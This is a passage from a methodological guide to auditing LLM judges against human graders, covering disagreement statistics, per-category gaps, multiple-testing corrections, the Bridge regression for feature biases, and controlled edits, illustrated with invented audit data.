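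The usual grading form makes people choose one verdict, which hides this. Imagine ten clinicians grading one answer. Five think that only a fail is defensible, and five think that either verdict is. If those five fail an answer when in doubt, the form records ten fails. If they pass it when in doubt, it records five of each, although nobody's opinion has changed. Guerdan and colleagues express the general relation as

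recorded verdicts = F × E × considered opinions

Here the considered opinions are the shares of assessors who, after careful reading, would accept only a pass, only a fail, or either. E describes slips of attention, and F describes how people pick one verdict when they accept both. An auditor needs to know both E and F to recover the considered opinions from the recorded verdicts. The model simplifies by assuming that E and F are the same for all assessors.

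A judge may rate ambiguous items differently from people, and this can affect which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial LLMs rate toxicity on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. The judge chosen by the standard method performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that allowed for several defensible ratings. This result comes from one task, and the difference will be smaller where few items are ambiguous.

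An auditor can ask assessors for a response set, which contains every verdict they consider reasonable under the rubric, instead of a forced choice. For pass/fail grading, the form needs three options: only a pass is reasonable, only a fail is reasonable, or both are. It's also worth asking which verdict the assessor would give if forced to choose, since most LLM judges return a single verdict. Ideally, the LLM judge should answer in the same form.

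The team must then decide how to count an answer that could go either way. In the invented medical category, the judge passed all 20 borderline answers, and people forced to choose failed 16 of them. If most clinicians would accept either verdict on these answers, the gap depends on the team's policy:

| How the team counts the 20 borderline answers | Human pass rate | Judge pass rate | Signed gap (points) |
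|---|---|---|---|
| By the forced choice | 60% | 76% | +16 |
| Pass, if most clinicians find a pass defensible | 76% | 76% | 0 |
| Fail, if most clinicians find a fail defensible | 56% | 76% | +20 |

A team might well choose the strictest rule for medical advice and the most permissive for creative writing. It should choose before seeing the judge's results. If borderline answers account for most of a gap, a clearer rubric may help more than a better judge.

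### Whose judgment is the reference

Different groups of people may also have different standards. Jha compared experts with crowd workers on the 2,885 MultiPref items where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these items and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

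Some of this difference is probably ordinary variation between individuals. Suppose the experts and crowd workers had identical standards, and each person had a two-in-three chance of giving an item's usual label (first response, second response or tie). Two people would disagree half the time, as the MultiPref experts did, and a unanimous expert pair and a unanimous crowd pair would still differ on about 20% of items. Real items vary in difficulty, so that figure would change, but 23.6% is not far above it. Comparing the experts with a second pair of experts would show how much of the difference comes from expertise.

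A judge's measured agreement also depends on which group of assessors it is compared with. Jha tested three open-weight LLM judges, and all of them agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority. The gap was 3.7 to 6.9 points on items where the judge gave the same answer in both orders of presentation. Over all items it was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the three judges the interval for the gap touched zero. The cause is unknown. Even so, anyone who reports that a judge "agrees with humans" needs to specify which humans, and Jha recommends reporting the group and keeping each assessor's labels.

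The right group of assessors depends on what the scores are for. If a team wants to know whether users find its answers clear, it needs typical users, even if an editor would disagree with them. If it wants to know whether medical advice is safe, it needs clinicians. The invented audit could use clinicians for medical advice, programmers for code and ordinary readers for stories, as long as its report identifies each group.

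Even well-chosen assessors make mistakes, so some auditors would prefer that an expert review every disagreement and decide who was right. The case for this is strongest when answers can be checked, as in mathematics or drug dosing. If a judge fails an answer because it recommends an overdose that two clinicians missed, the audit should not count that as a false fail.

There are also good reasons to keep the original human labels as the standard. People treat a judge's scores as a substitute for human grading, so whether the judge reproduces that grading matters in itself. On matters of taste, an expert reviewer may only add another opinion. Reviewing only the disagreements favours the judge, because it corrects human errors where the judge was right but leaves errors that both made.

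Suppose an expert reviews the 20 disputed medical answers and sides with the judge on five. The judge then seems to be right on 85 of 100 answers. If the expert also reviews 20 of the 80 undisputed answers and finds that the judge and the assessors were both wrong on one, that suggests about four such errors among the 80, which lowers the estimate to 81 of 100. The correction is very uncertain because it rests on only 20 undisputed answers, but leaving it out would assume that the judge and the assessors never make the same mistake.

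An auditor can calculate the main gaps between the judge and the assessors from the original labels and report the expert review separately. The expert should grade disputed and undisputed answers in random order, without seeing either verdict or knowing which answers are in dispute. If the expert agrees with the judge on a disputed answer, the assessors probably made an error, while agreement with the assessors strengthens the case against the judge, particularly if the original panel was unanimous.

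## Measuring disagreement in each category

Every answer in the random audit sample now has a verdict from the judge and a reference label. The auditor makes the same calculations for each category and keeps the adversarial set out of them. For the two invented categories with a clear gap, the results are:

| Measure (invented data, 95% intervals in brackets) | Medical advice | Creative writing |
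|---|---|---|
| Both pass / judge only / human only / both fail | 58 / 18 / 2 / 22 | 60 / 3 / 17 / 20 |
| Signed gap, in points | +16 (8 to 24) | −14 (−22 to −6) |
| Exact McNemar p | 0.0004 | 0.003 |
| Sensitivity | 97% (89 to 99) | 78% (67 to 86) |
| Specificity | 55% (40 to 69) | 87% (68 to 95) |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | 0.53 |

### The four counts

Every other figure in the table comes from the four counts, so readers can calculate whatever else they need if an auditor publishes them. The counts also show the direction of the errors. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models' responses respect human rights, compared judgments by Grok, Gemini, Fanar and ChatGPT with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. Fanar's ratio of missed violations to wrong flags was about 14 to one with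 one prompt and 20 to one with another, but only five to one when the prompt included examples. ChatGPT wrongly flagged acceptable responses more often than it missed violations, whichever prompt it was given.

The auditor needs a fifth count, of outputs for which the judge returned no verdict. Fanar's safety filter blocked it from grading a disproportionate share of the responses that violated rights. If the auditor drops such outputs, the other counts no longer describe the whole category.

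### The signed gap and McNemar's test

With b false passes, c false fails and n outputs,

signed gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

For medical advice, the standard error is √(20 − 2.56) / 100, or 4.2 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 8 points. The formula accounts for the judge and the assessors having graded the same answers. Treating 76% and 60% as pass rates from two separate samples would widen the margin to 13 points.

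This interval is too narrow in small samples. If b and c are both zero, it has no width, even if people graded very few outputs. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to compare methods for samples of 15 to 100 items. For this kind of gap, Arawjo recommends a correction by Bonett and Price, which adds one to b, one to c and two to n. The medical interval becomes 7 to 24. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals, which are calculated from many random resamples of the data. On paired pass/fail data, no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items.

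McNemar's test calculates how likely chance is to produce such a gap. If the judge is as lenient as the assessors, each disagreement is equally likely to be a false pass or a false fail. With 20 disagreements, the probability of a split of 18 to 2 or more uneven, in either direction, is 0.0004. For 17 to 3 it is 0.003. The exact test is conservative, so Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer a "mid-p" version that counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives 0.0002 and 0.0015 here.

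Like the gap, the p-value does not measure how much the judge and the assessors disagree. For the invented code answers, the p-value is 1 even though they disagree on ten verdicts, five in each direction.

The test's power depends on the number of disagreements and how lopsided they are. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which used McNemar's test to compare versions of a judge on 400 items, estimates that 40 to 50 disagreements are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. That estimate corresponds to a split of roughly 70 to 30. The invented categories need only 20 disagreements because their splits are much more uneven.

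### Sensitivity and specificity

The judge's weakness on medical advice is its low specificity. On creative writing, it catches most bad answers but rejects 22% of the good ones.

For a single share p based on n outputs, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

The value n is the number of outputs that human assessors passed, for sensitivity, or failed, for specificity. Medical specificity is based on 40 answers, which gives an interval of 40% to 69%. Creative specificity is based on only 23.

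Unlike the signed gap, sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the share of good answers. Specificity can still change with the kind of bad answer, as in the invented adversarial set.

### What kappa leaves out

The two medical pass rates imply chance agreement of 0.76 × 0.60 + 0.24 × 0.40, or 0.552, so kappa is

(0.80 − 0.552) / (1 − 0.552) = 0.55

The figure for the creative category is 0.53, and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.17. Kappa, like raw agreement, does not show that the judge is too lenient in one category and too strict in the other.

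Kappa can be slightly higher for a biased judge than for an unbiased one. *Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI*, a study of how consistently people read spinal scans, describes the paradox that unbalanced totals can produce a higher kappa than balanced ones. If the 20 medical disagreements had split ten to ten, the gap would have been zero, but kappa would have been slightly lower, at 0.54.

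Calculating kappa for each category can still show where agreement is poor. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Overall kappas were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Kappas for the seven criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

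### Why kappa falls when one label dominates

Suppose the medical judge keeps the same sensitivity and specificity while the assistant's answers improve:

| Human pass rate | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 55% | 0.55 | +16 |
| 93% | 94% | 87% | 0.52 | 0 |
| 99% | 96% | 95% | 0.21 | −3 |

Two graders who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if neither reads the answers. This leaves little room to improve on chance, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. In the last row, the judge is no worse at telling good answers from bad, but the low kappa still reflects a real problem, because bad answers are so rare that human assessors would agree with only one in seven of the judge's fails.

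Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that works with any number of graders, with missing verdicts, and with ordered or numerical scores:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The expected disagreement is how often two verdicts drawn at random from the whole set would differ. As with kappa, 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) used alpha to compare LLM judges with themselves and with each other, but not with people. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 questions that asked for advice in regulated fields or for automated decisions, and 56 about violence, crime and similar harms. Google Translate put the questions and answers into five more languages. Six judges then gave yes-or-no verdicts on six criteria, including whether the answer was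 a refusal and whether it was safe.

The judge Command-A's verdicts on refusal matched across languages 99.89% of the time in the advice category, but alpha was 0.00. In the violence category, they matched only 95.97% of the time, but alpha was 0.91. A single "yes" among 1,800 verdicts, with the rest "no", would produce exactly the advice figures, because observed and expected disagreement would both be 0.11%, making alpha zero. The violence figures imply that the rarer label made up about a third of the verdicts. The advice results therefore don't show that Command-A was inconsistent about refusals, because there were almost no refusals to test it on.

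A low alpha can also reflect real disagreement. The six judges agreed with each other on whether the advice responses were safe 74% to 79% of the time, depending on the language, but alpha was just below zero in every language. Claude Haiku 4.5 considered most of these responses unsafe, unlike the other judges. Alpha for violence was between 0.42 and 0.61.

Some researchers replace kappa when labels are skewed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information beyond raw agreement. AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two pass rates. In the last row of the table above, PABAK is 0.93 and AC1 is 0.96, although the judge passes 45% of bad answers. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater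 agreement in radiological studies* notes that the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "substantial", don't apply to AC1.

These alternatives can also hide disagreement about the rarer label. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked an LLM's annotations and marked nearly all of them correct. The experts agreed on 92.6% of the annotations, but their kappa was only 0.067, which the paper attributes to the skewed labels. The figures imply that each expert rejected about 4% of the annotations. Two people who each rejected 4% at random would agree on about 92%, so the experts hardly ever rejected the same ones. Auditors should report the number of outputs with the rarer label alongside whichever coefficient they use.

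### Comparison with the human baseline

In the invented medical audit, any two of the three clinicians agree on 88 of the 100 answers, while the judge agrees with a clinician on 78, on average. The judge is also more lenient. Its pass rate is 16 points above the majority's 60%, whereas no clinician's can be more than six points from the majority's, because the majority outvoted each clinician on only six answers.

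Published comparisons often leave more doubt than their conclusions suggest. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six people and an LLM judge labelled 90 responses, with two people labelling each response. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the people, and 0.76 between the people themselves. *EUDAIMONIA* concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with each other. However, the kappa between people has a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so a noticeably worse judge could have given the same result.

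*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges' kappas with those between pairs of five experts. On whether a proposed law was valid, the judge had a kappa of 0.82 with the consensus label, which is at the bottom of the expert pairs' range of 0.82 to 0.91. The judge also had the advantage of being compared with a consensus rather than with an individual expert.

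When people agree little with each other, a judge that matches their level of agreement has only weak support. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether models abandon correct positions under pressure. On 30 shared items, kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge. The paper suggests that most of the disagreement comes from unclear cases near the boundary between labels, not from a systematic failure by the judge. That may be right, but kappa alone cannot show it, because a judge that resolved every unclear case in the same direction could have a similar kappa.

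The result of the comparison can differ between criteria. When Calderon and colleagues applied their alternative annotator test to descriptions of skin lesions, every LLM passed for colour features but did poorly on shape features.

### Graded scores

For graded scores, the signed gap becomes the judge's score minus the human score, averaged over all outputs. Its 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n. This average may not show that a judge avoids extreme scores. In Lee and colleagues' simulation of peer-review grades, the judge gave too many middle grades and too few at either end. Calculating the average difference separately for outputs that people scored low, medium and high would reveal this pattern.

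Weighted kappa counts large errors more heavily than small ones. With quadratic weights, a two-grade error counts four times as much as a one-grade error. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reports a weighted kappa of 0.84 between its judge and experts on how well a proposed law's structure matches the true one. The judge was within one grade of the experts on 98.5% of 135 items.

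Correlation ignores a constant difference, so a judge that scored every answer 20 points higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. The intraclass correlation that Li and colleagues used in the grading-scale study penalises this difference. Averaging scores can also raise correlations. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people and judges on 300 responses. Across single responses, the correlation was only 0.14 for deference and 0.60 for guardedness. Across the 25 models' averages, the correlation for guardedness was 0.78. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare models but too unreliable to grade individual answers.

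A judge's graded scores may need correction even when they agree closely with human scores. Arawjo simulated studies that used raw judge scores to compare groups of outputs with no real difference between them. On five-point scales, the risk of a false finding was highest when weighted kappa or intraclass correlation was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a precise judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias can produce a statistically significant difference.

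Labels without a natural order need a full table of judge labels against human labels. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, which used three labels, 44 of the 102 disagreements fell in one of the table's six disagreement cells. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare labels when such a table has too many cells to estimate.

### Pairwise choices

When a judge picks the better of two responses, "first" and "second" are arbitrary labels. Comparing how often the judge and people choose the first response can reveal only position bias. To find other biases, the auditor should relabel each choice by a feature such as whether system A's response won, and then calculate the signed gap as before. The auditor should show the judge every pair in both orders and decide beforehand how to count ties.

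Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 pairwise choices from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They measured each judge's agreement with the benchmark labels, its consistency over repeated runs, and its bias towards longer responses or responses in a particular position. They suppressed the judges' built-in reasoning where possible, so the results may not apply to judges that reason before answering.

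They report four main findings:

- **Agreement looks much better without correction for chance.** On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51.
- **Rankings do not carry over between benchmarks.** Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.
- **A consistent judge can be badly biased.** Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 over repeated runs, but its rate of choosing the first response was 19 points away from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of the same problem.
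- **Length had little effect.** The correlation between a response's extra length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge, under a single prompt design.

Norman and colleagues attribute the first finding to chance agreement, but that probably explains only a small part of it. If the three labels (first, second and tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be about a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The match rate leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. In the 400 MT-Bench pairs that *Judging the Judges* used, 24% of the human labels were ties. A judge that never declared a tie and matched the human label in 85% of the other pairs would agree with people on only 64% of all pairs, with a kappa of about 0.43. An auditor should calculate raw agreement and kappa on the same items.

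The ranking result is more directly relevant to an audit by category, since it suggests that the best judge for one kind of output may be a poor choice for another. However, the MT-Bench kappas were so close together that small differences could change a judge's rank considerably. The length result describes only the judges, and an auditor would also need to know whether length affects them more than it affects people.

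RewardBench also provides an extreme case of skewed labels. Its standard setup always puts the better response first, so the reference label never varies. A judge's agreement then equals its chance agreement, so kappa is zero however accurate the judge is. After Norman and colleagues randomised the order, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

### Many categories at once

If a judge has no real gap in any category, the expected number of false alarms is the number of tests times the significance level. For 60 tests at the 5% level, the expected number is three, as *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) points out. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor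 flags.

*Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes the procedure for 20 tests. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is no more than (i / 20) × 0.05. That result and every result with a smaller p-value count as significant.

Suppose the invented audit had ten categories, with p-values of 0.0004, 0.003, 0.012, 0.018, 0.04, 0.21, 0.35, 0.60, 1 and 1. Five are below 0.05. The first five Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the four smallest p-values are significant. Bonferroni's limit is 0.005 for every test, and only medical advice and creative writing have p-values below it.

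*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tested the corrections on data with planted effects. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the effects than Bonferroni did, but a much larger share of its findings were false. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore reasonable for choosing categories for further study. Before announcing that a judge is biased in a particular category, an auditor should use the stricter Bonferroni correction or confirm the gap on new data.

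The auditor also has to decide which tests to correct together. Four categories, three criteria and two judges make 24 tests, and correcting only within each category would leave many chances for a false alarm. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) applied no correction across its nine domains and therefore treats patterns across them as descriptive. Tests of several criteria on the same outputs are dependent, unlike tests on separate categories, which are roughly independent. For dependent tests, Calderon and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which is stricter and would flag only two of the ten invented categories.

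### Small categories

The exact McNemar test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six disagreements, even if they all go the same way. At a disagreement rate of 20%, a category needs about 30 outputs to produce six. In a smaller category, a non-significant result may mean only that the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

If the audit included 20 legal answers, with two false passes and one false fail, the p-value would be 1, but the Bonett–Price interval for the gap would run from −15 to +24 points. The judge could be more lenient on legal answers than it is on medical advice. Even if it had agreed with the assessors on all 20 answers, the interval would be ±13 points.

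An auditor can claim that a judge is neither lenient nor strict in a category only if the gap's interval lies entirely within a tolerance fixed in advance. With a tolerance of 10 points, the invented factual questions (−5 to +7) and code (−7 to +7) qualify, but the legal answers do not. An auditor should also compare categories directly, because a significant gap in one and an insignificant gap in another don't show that the two gaps differ. The medical gap is 15 points larger than the factual one, and the interval for that difference is about 5 to 25, so the difference is probably real.

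Partial pooling can make estimates for small categories less erratic. It moves each category's gap towards the average of all the categories, and moves it further when the category has less data:

pooled gap = w × category's own gap + (1 − w) × average gap

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the category's gap, and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between categories. The four main invented categories have an average gap of 0.75 points, and their spread gives an estimated τ of 11.7. If the 20 legal answers had instead included six false passes and no false fails, the legal gap would be +30, with a standard error of 10.2. That gap would get a weight of 0.57, and the pooled gap would be +17. The medical gap, based on 100 answers, would fall only from +16 to +14.

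An auditor would usually fit a mixed-effects logistic regression, as *Judging the Judges* did to handle repeated verdicts on the same items. Partial pooling reduces error on average, but it can make a truly unusual category look ordinary, which is a serious drawback in an audit meant to find such categories. Four categories also give only a rough estimate of τ. The auditor should therefore publish each category's own gap and interval beside the pooled figure, and collect more labels if the two would lead to different decisions.

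## Finding out what drives a gap

The invented judge passes 14 fewer creative answers per hundred than the human assessors do, but the signed gap doesn't show why. Creative answers are often long, and the judge may be too strict on long answers in every category. If so, an instruction about length might close the gap, and long answers in the other categories need checking too. If the judge instead gives too little credit for originality, neither step will help.

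### Confounding between a category and a feature

An auditor can start by dividing each category by length. Suppose the division gives these results:

| Invented answers | Number | Only judge passes | Only human passes | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative, long | 70 | 1 | 15 | −20 |
| Creative, short | 30 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Factual, long | 10 | 0 | 2 | −20 |
| Factual, short | 90 | 4 | 1 | +3 |

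Here the gap depends on the answer's length. Short creative answers show no gap, and long factual answers show the same gap as long creative ones. Length and category are confounded because most creative answers are long, so the table by category makes an effect of length look like an effect of creativity. If the gap had been −14 points among both long and short creative answers, length could not have explained it.

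The evidence is weakest for the long factual answers, because there are only ten and the 95% interval for their gap runs from −48 to +15 points. An auditor who suspects that length drives the gap should collect more long answers outside the creative category.

Confounding can produce a strong correlation between variables that are barely related. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) studied a score computed inside a language model, not a judge's verdict, but the problem is the same. Across all responses, the score's correlation with length was −0.758. The responses came from groups with different prompts, and the groups' average response lengths differed by a factor of about 38. Within one group, the score's correlation with length was −0.025, while its correlation with whether the response was unfair was 0.690. Responses in that group were all short, which limits how much length could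 matter.

An LLM judge's scores can mislead in a similar way. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) altered a model's internal workings to make its replies less empathetic, and a GPT-4o judge's score for one kind of empathy fell by 0.40 points. But the judge also rewarded longer replies, and with length and prompt held fixed, the drop was only 0.13 points, which is within sampling error. Length does not explain every suspected bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated how much judges favour their own outputs, and the estimates barely changed when it controlled for length.

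The effect of length can also vary between datasets. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four judges on six datasets. Accuracy generally fell as outputs grew longer on three of the datasets, but the six shared no common pattern.

### The Bridge model

Dividing by length, tone and layout at once would soon leave only a few answers in each group. A regression can consider several features together. Maia Polo and colleagues developed one for this purpose, called Bridge. It assumes that each output has a hidden score for how good people find it, and that the judge's hidden score is

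judge's score = β × human score + γ₁ × feature₁ + γ₂ × feature₂ + …

β measures how strongly the judge's score follows the human one. Each γ is the extra credit or penalty that the judge gives a feature, beyond what people give it. A judge can like long answers and still have a γ of zero for length, provided that people like them equally.

An ordered logit model turns hidden scores into visible grades:

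probability of grade k or lower = σ(cut-off above k − hidden score)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The judge and the assessors have separate cut-offs, which absorb any leniency that applies equally to all outputs. Pass/fail grading has a single cut-off. If that is zero, an answer with a human score of 1 has a 73% chance of passing with an assessor. Suppose the judge has the same cut-off, a β of 1, and a γ of −0.5 for each standard deviation of length. For an answer two standard deviations longer than average, the judge's score is 1 − 2 × 0.5, or zero, so its chance of passing falls to 50%.

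Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so Maia Polo and colleagues fit the model in three steps:

1. Find the judge's probability of giving each grade. If the judge answers without reasoning first, the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers are enough. Otherwise, run it many times on the same output (50 times in their study) and count the grades.
2. Convert these probabilities into a hidden score and cut-offs for the judge. For pass/fail verdicts, the score is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a pass. A judge that passes an answer in 40 of 50 runs gives it a score of log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39.
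3. Substitute (judge's score − γ × features) / β for the human score, and find the values of β, γ and the human cut-offs that make the assessors' actual grades most likely.

With pass/fail labels, the third step is an ordinary logistic regression of the human verdict on the judge's score and the features. If the coefficient is a for the judge's score and b for length, then β = 1/a and γ = −b/a. γ is negative if people preferred the longer answers among those the judge scored equally.

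To test whether a γ is zero, the auditor divides the estimate by its standard error. In a large sample, a result beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The auditor can also include the output category as a feature. If the coefficient for "creative" drops to about zero when length is added to the regression, length accounts for the gap.

### What Bridge found

Maia Polo and colleagues applied Bridge to two datasets. The first, BigGen Bench, has about 2,780 responses that people graded from 1 to 5 using detailed rubrics. The second is 5,000 single-turn queries from Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two anonymous models. The researchers began with 47 features of the responses, such as word count and creativity, and merged those that overlapped. The table shows three of the resulting features, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means people favoured the feature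 more than the judge did.

| Judge | Length, BigGen | Length, Arena | Creativity, BigGen | Creativity, Arena | Bold text, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.39 | −0.54 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −0.83 | −2.05 | 0.04 | −1.27 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.43 | −1.02 | 0.09 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| LLaMa-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.78 | −1.61 | 0.06 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −0.44 | −1.17 | 0.09 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
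| Prometheus-v2 | −0.74 | −1.20 | 0.02 | −0.77 | 0.62 |

After correction for multiple tests, all the coefficients are significant at the 5% level except those for creativity on BigGen Bench. Length and creativity were in the same regression, so on Chatbot Arena each is associated with the gap even when the other is held constant. For a category like the invented creative answers, both explanations could be partly right. However, the creativity scores came from GPT-4o-mini, so they reflect that model's standard of creativity.

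The length result contradicts a common belief that LLM judges are biased towards long answers. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, has a version that corrects for length. But when Maia Polo and colleagues tested AlpacaEval's main judge, GPT-4-Turbo, it also favoured shorter answers than people did. The researchers suggest that the earlier work reached a different conclusion because it compared whole systems instead of individual responses.

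Other comparisons with people still find a bias towards length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less. When people called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the judge, the outputs and the method, so an auditor cannot assume it in advance.

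### Limits of the regression

Bridge may make a judge look biased against length when it is only inaccurate. Suppose human scores have a correlation of 0.5 with length, and a judge's score is the human score plus random error with the same variance. This judge has no length bias, but a linear version of the regression would give a γ of −0.67, because when the judge gives two answers the same unreliable score, people will probably prefer the longer one. The effect grows as the judge gets less accurate, which may be why the coefficients for GPT-4.1-nano are about two to four times those for GPT-4.1.

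This is a form of misspecification, which Maia Polo and colleagues call the method's main limitation. The estimates can be wrong if the equation has the wrong shape or omits an important feature. In a simulation, the researchers added a curve to the straight-line relation and still recovered γ closely unless the distortion was extreme. The simulation did not include random errors of the kind described above.

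They also divided the Chatbot Arena queries into technical and non-technical ones. For technical queries, no gap was significant after correction, and they suggest the differences arise mainly on subjective matters. However, the length coefficients for technical queries ranged from −0.60 to −2.36, about as large as before, and all were significant before correction. Three of the six judges had no significant length coefficient for non-technical queries either. The smaller samples probably explain much of the lack of significance.

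Small samples are a serious problem for an ordinary audit. With a random tenth of the Chatbot Arena data, or about 500 pairs, the method found only 8% of the effects that were significant in the full data, and with half the data it found 46%. A team with 400 human labels should test one or two features chosen in advance rather than 47.

Even a well-fitted regression describes only associations, since nobody changed the responses to see what would happen. Related features can also be hard to separate. When Maia Polo and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to responses with headers, the coefficient for headers fell to −1.01, but the coefficient for lists fell to −3.06. The instruction may have made the judge stricter about lists too, but we can't tell from the regression alone.

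### Testing a cause with a controlled edit

An auditor can test whether length causes the gap by changing only the length. An editor could shorten the 70 long invented stories without removing any events or images. The judge and the assessors would then grade the short versions, with different people grading the two versions of each story. People passed 55 of the 70 original stories and the judge passed 41. Suppose people pass 54 of the shortened stories and the judge passes 52. The gap would shrink from −20 percentage points to −3, so shortening the stories would have removed most of it. If the gap stayed near −20, length would not be the cause.

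The auditor edits the stories the same way as for an adversarial set, but here the stories should be a random sample from the category. Otherwise the auditor can't estimate how much of the category's gap the feature explains.

*Judging the Judges* used edits to test layout and length. When judges compared the same content in Markdown (a simple format for headings, lists and bold text) and in plain prose, four of the five strongly preferred Markdown. People might share that preference, since formatting might make text easier to read, so two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. With only 30 pairs, the smallest of these differences could be chance, but the largest could not. The Bridge study also found positive coefficients for bold text, and together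 the two studies make a more convincing case that formatting is a cause than either would alone.

The judges differed in how they responded to length. Given an original answer and a version about 2.8 times as long, Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer one 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter one. But when the shorter version was an answer with its end cut off, every judge chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. A judge's response to extra words therefore depends on what they add, so padding answers with filler tests something different from adding useful detail.

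*Judging the Judges* reports human preferences only for layout. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models trained to predict human preferences and collected human choices for 100 edited pairs per feature. It compares how often the model and people each favour the edited version, which corresponds to the signed gap in an audit. It also reports how often they disagree on the same pair, which corresponds to the rate of disagreement.

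The same edit can have different effects in different categories. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labeled responses with a date of 2025 or 1950, then swapped the dates. This shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 percentage points on factual questions from ELI5 and by 16 points on LitBench, a collection of creative writing. People may also trust a recent factual answer more than one from 1950, so part of the larger shift may be reasonable. An auditor should repeat an edit in every category where the feature might matter, and show assessors the same versions the judge sees.

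Few edits change only one feature. Shortening a story may remove the details that made it original, and turning prose into a list may drop the links between its steps. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should check a sample of the pairs for other differences.

### Reading and coding the disagreements

The quickest way for an auditor to get an idea of what to test, before running a regression or an edit, is to read the outputs on which the judge and the assessors disagreed. Two people can read the 17 false fails and three false passes in creative writing and note what is unusual about each. They then turn the notes into a short list of codes, such as "departs from the requested form" or "ends without a resolution", and apply the codes separately to see whether they agree.

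They should also code some outputs on which the judge and the assessors agreed, for comparison. In the table above, 15 of the 17 falsely failed stories (88%) are long, compared with 40 of the 60 stories that both passed (67%). The difference suggests that length matters, but with so few stories it could be due to chance.

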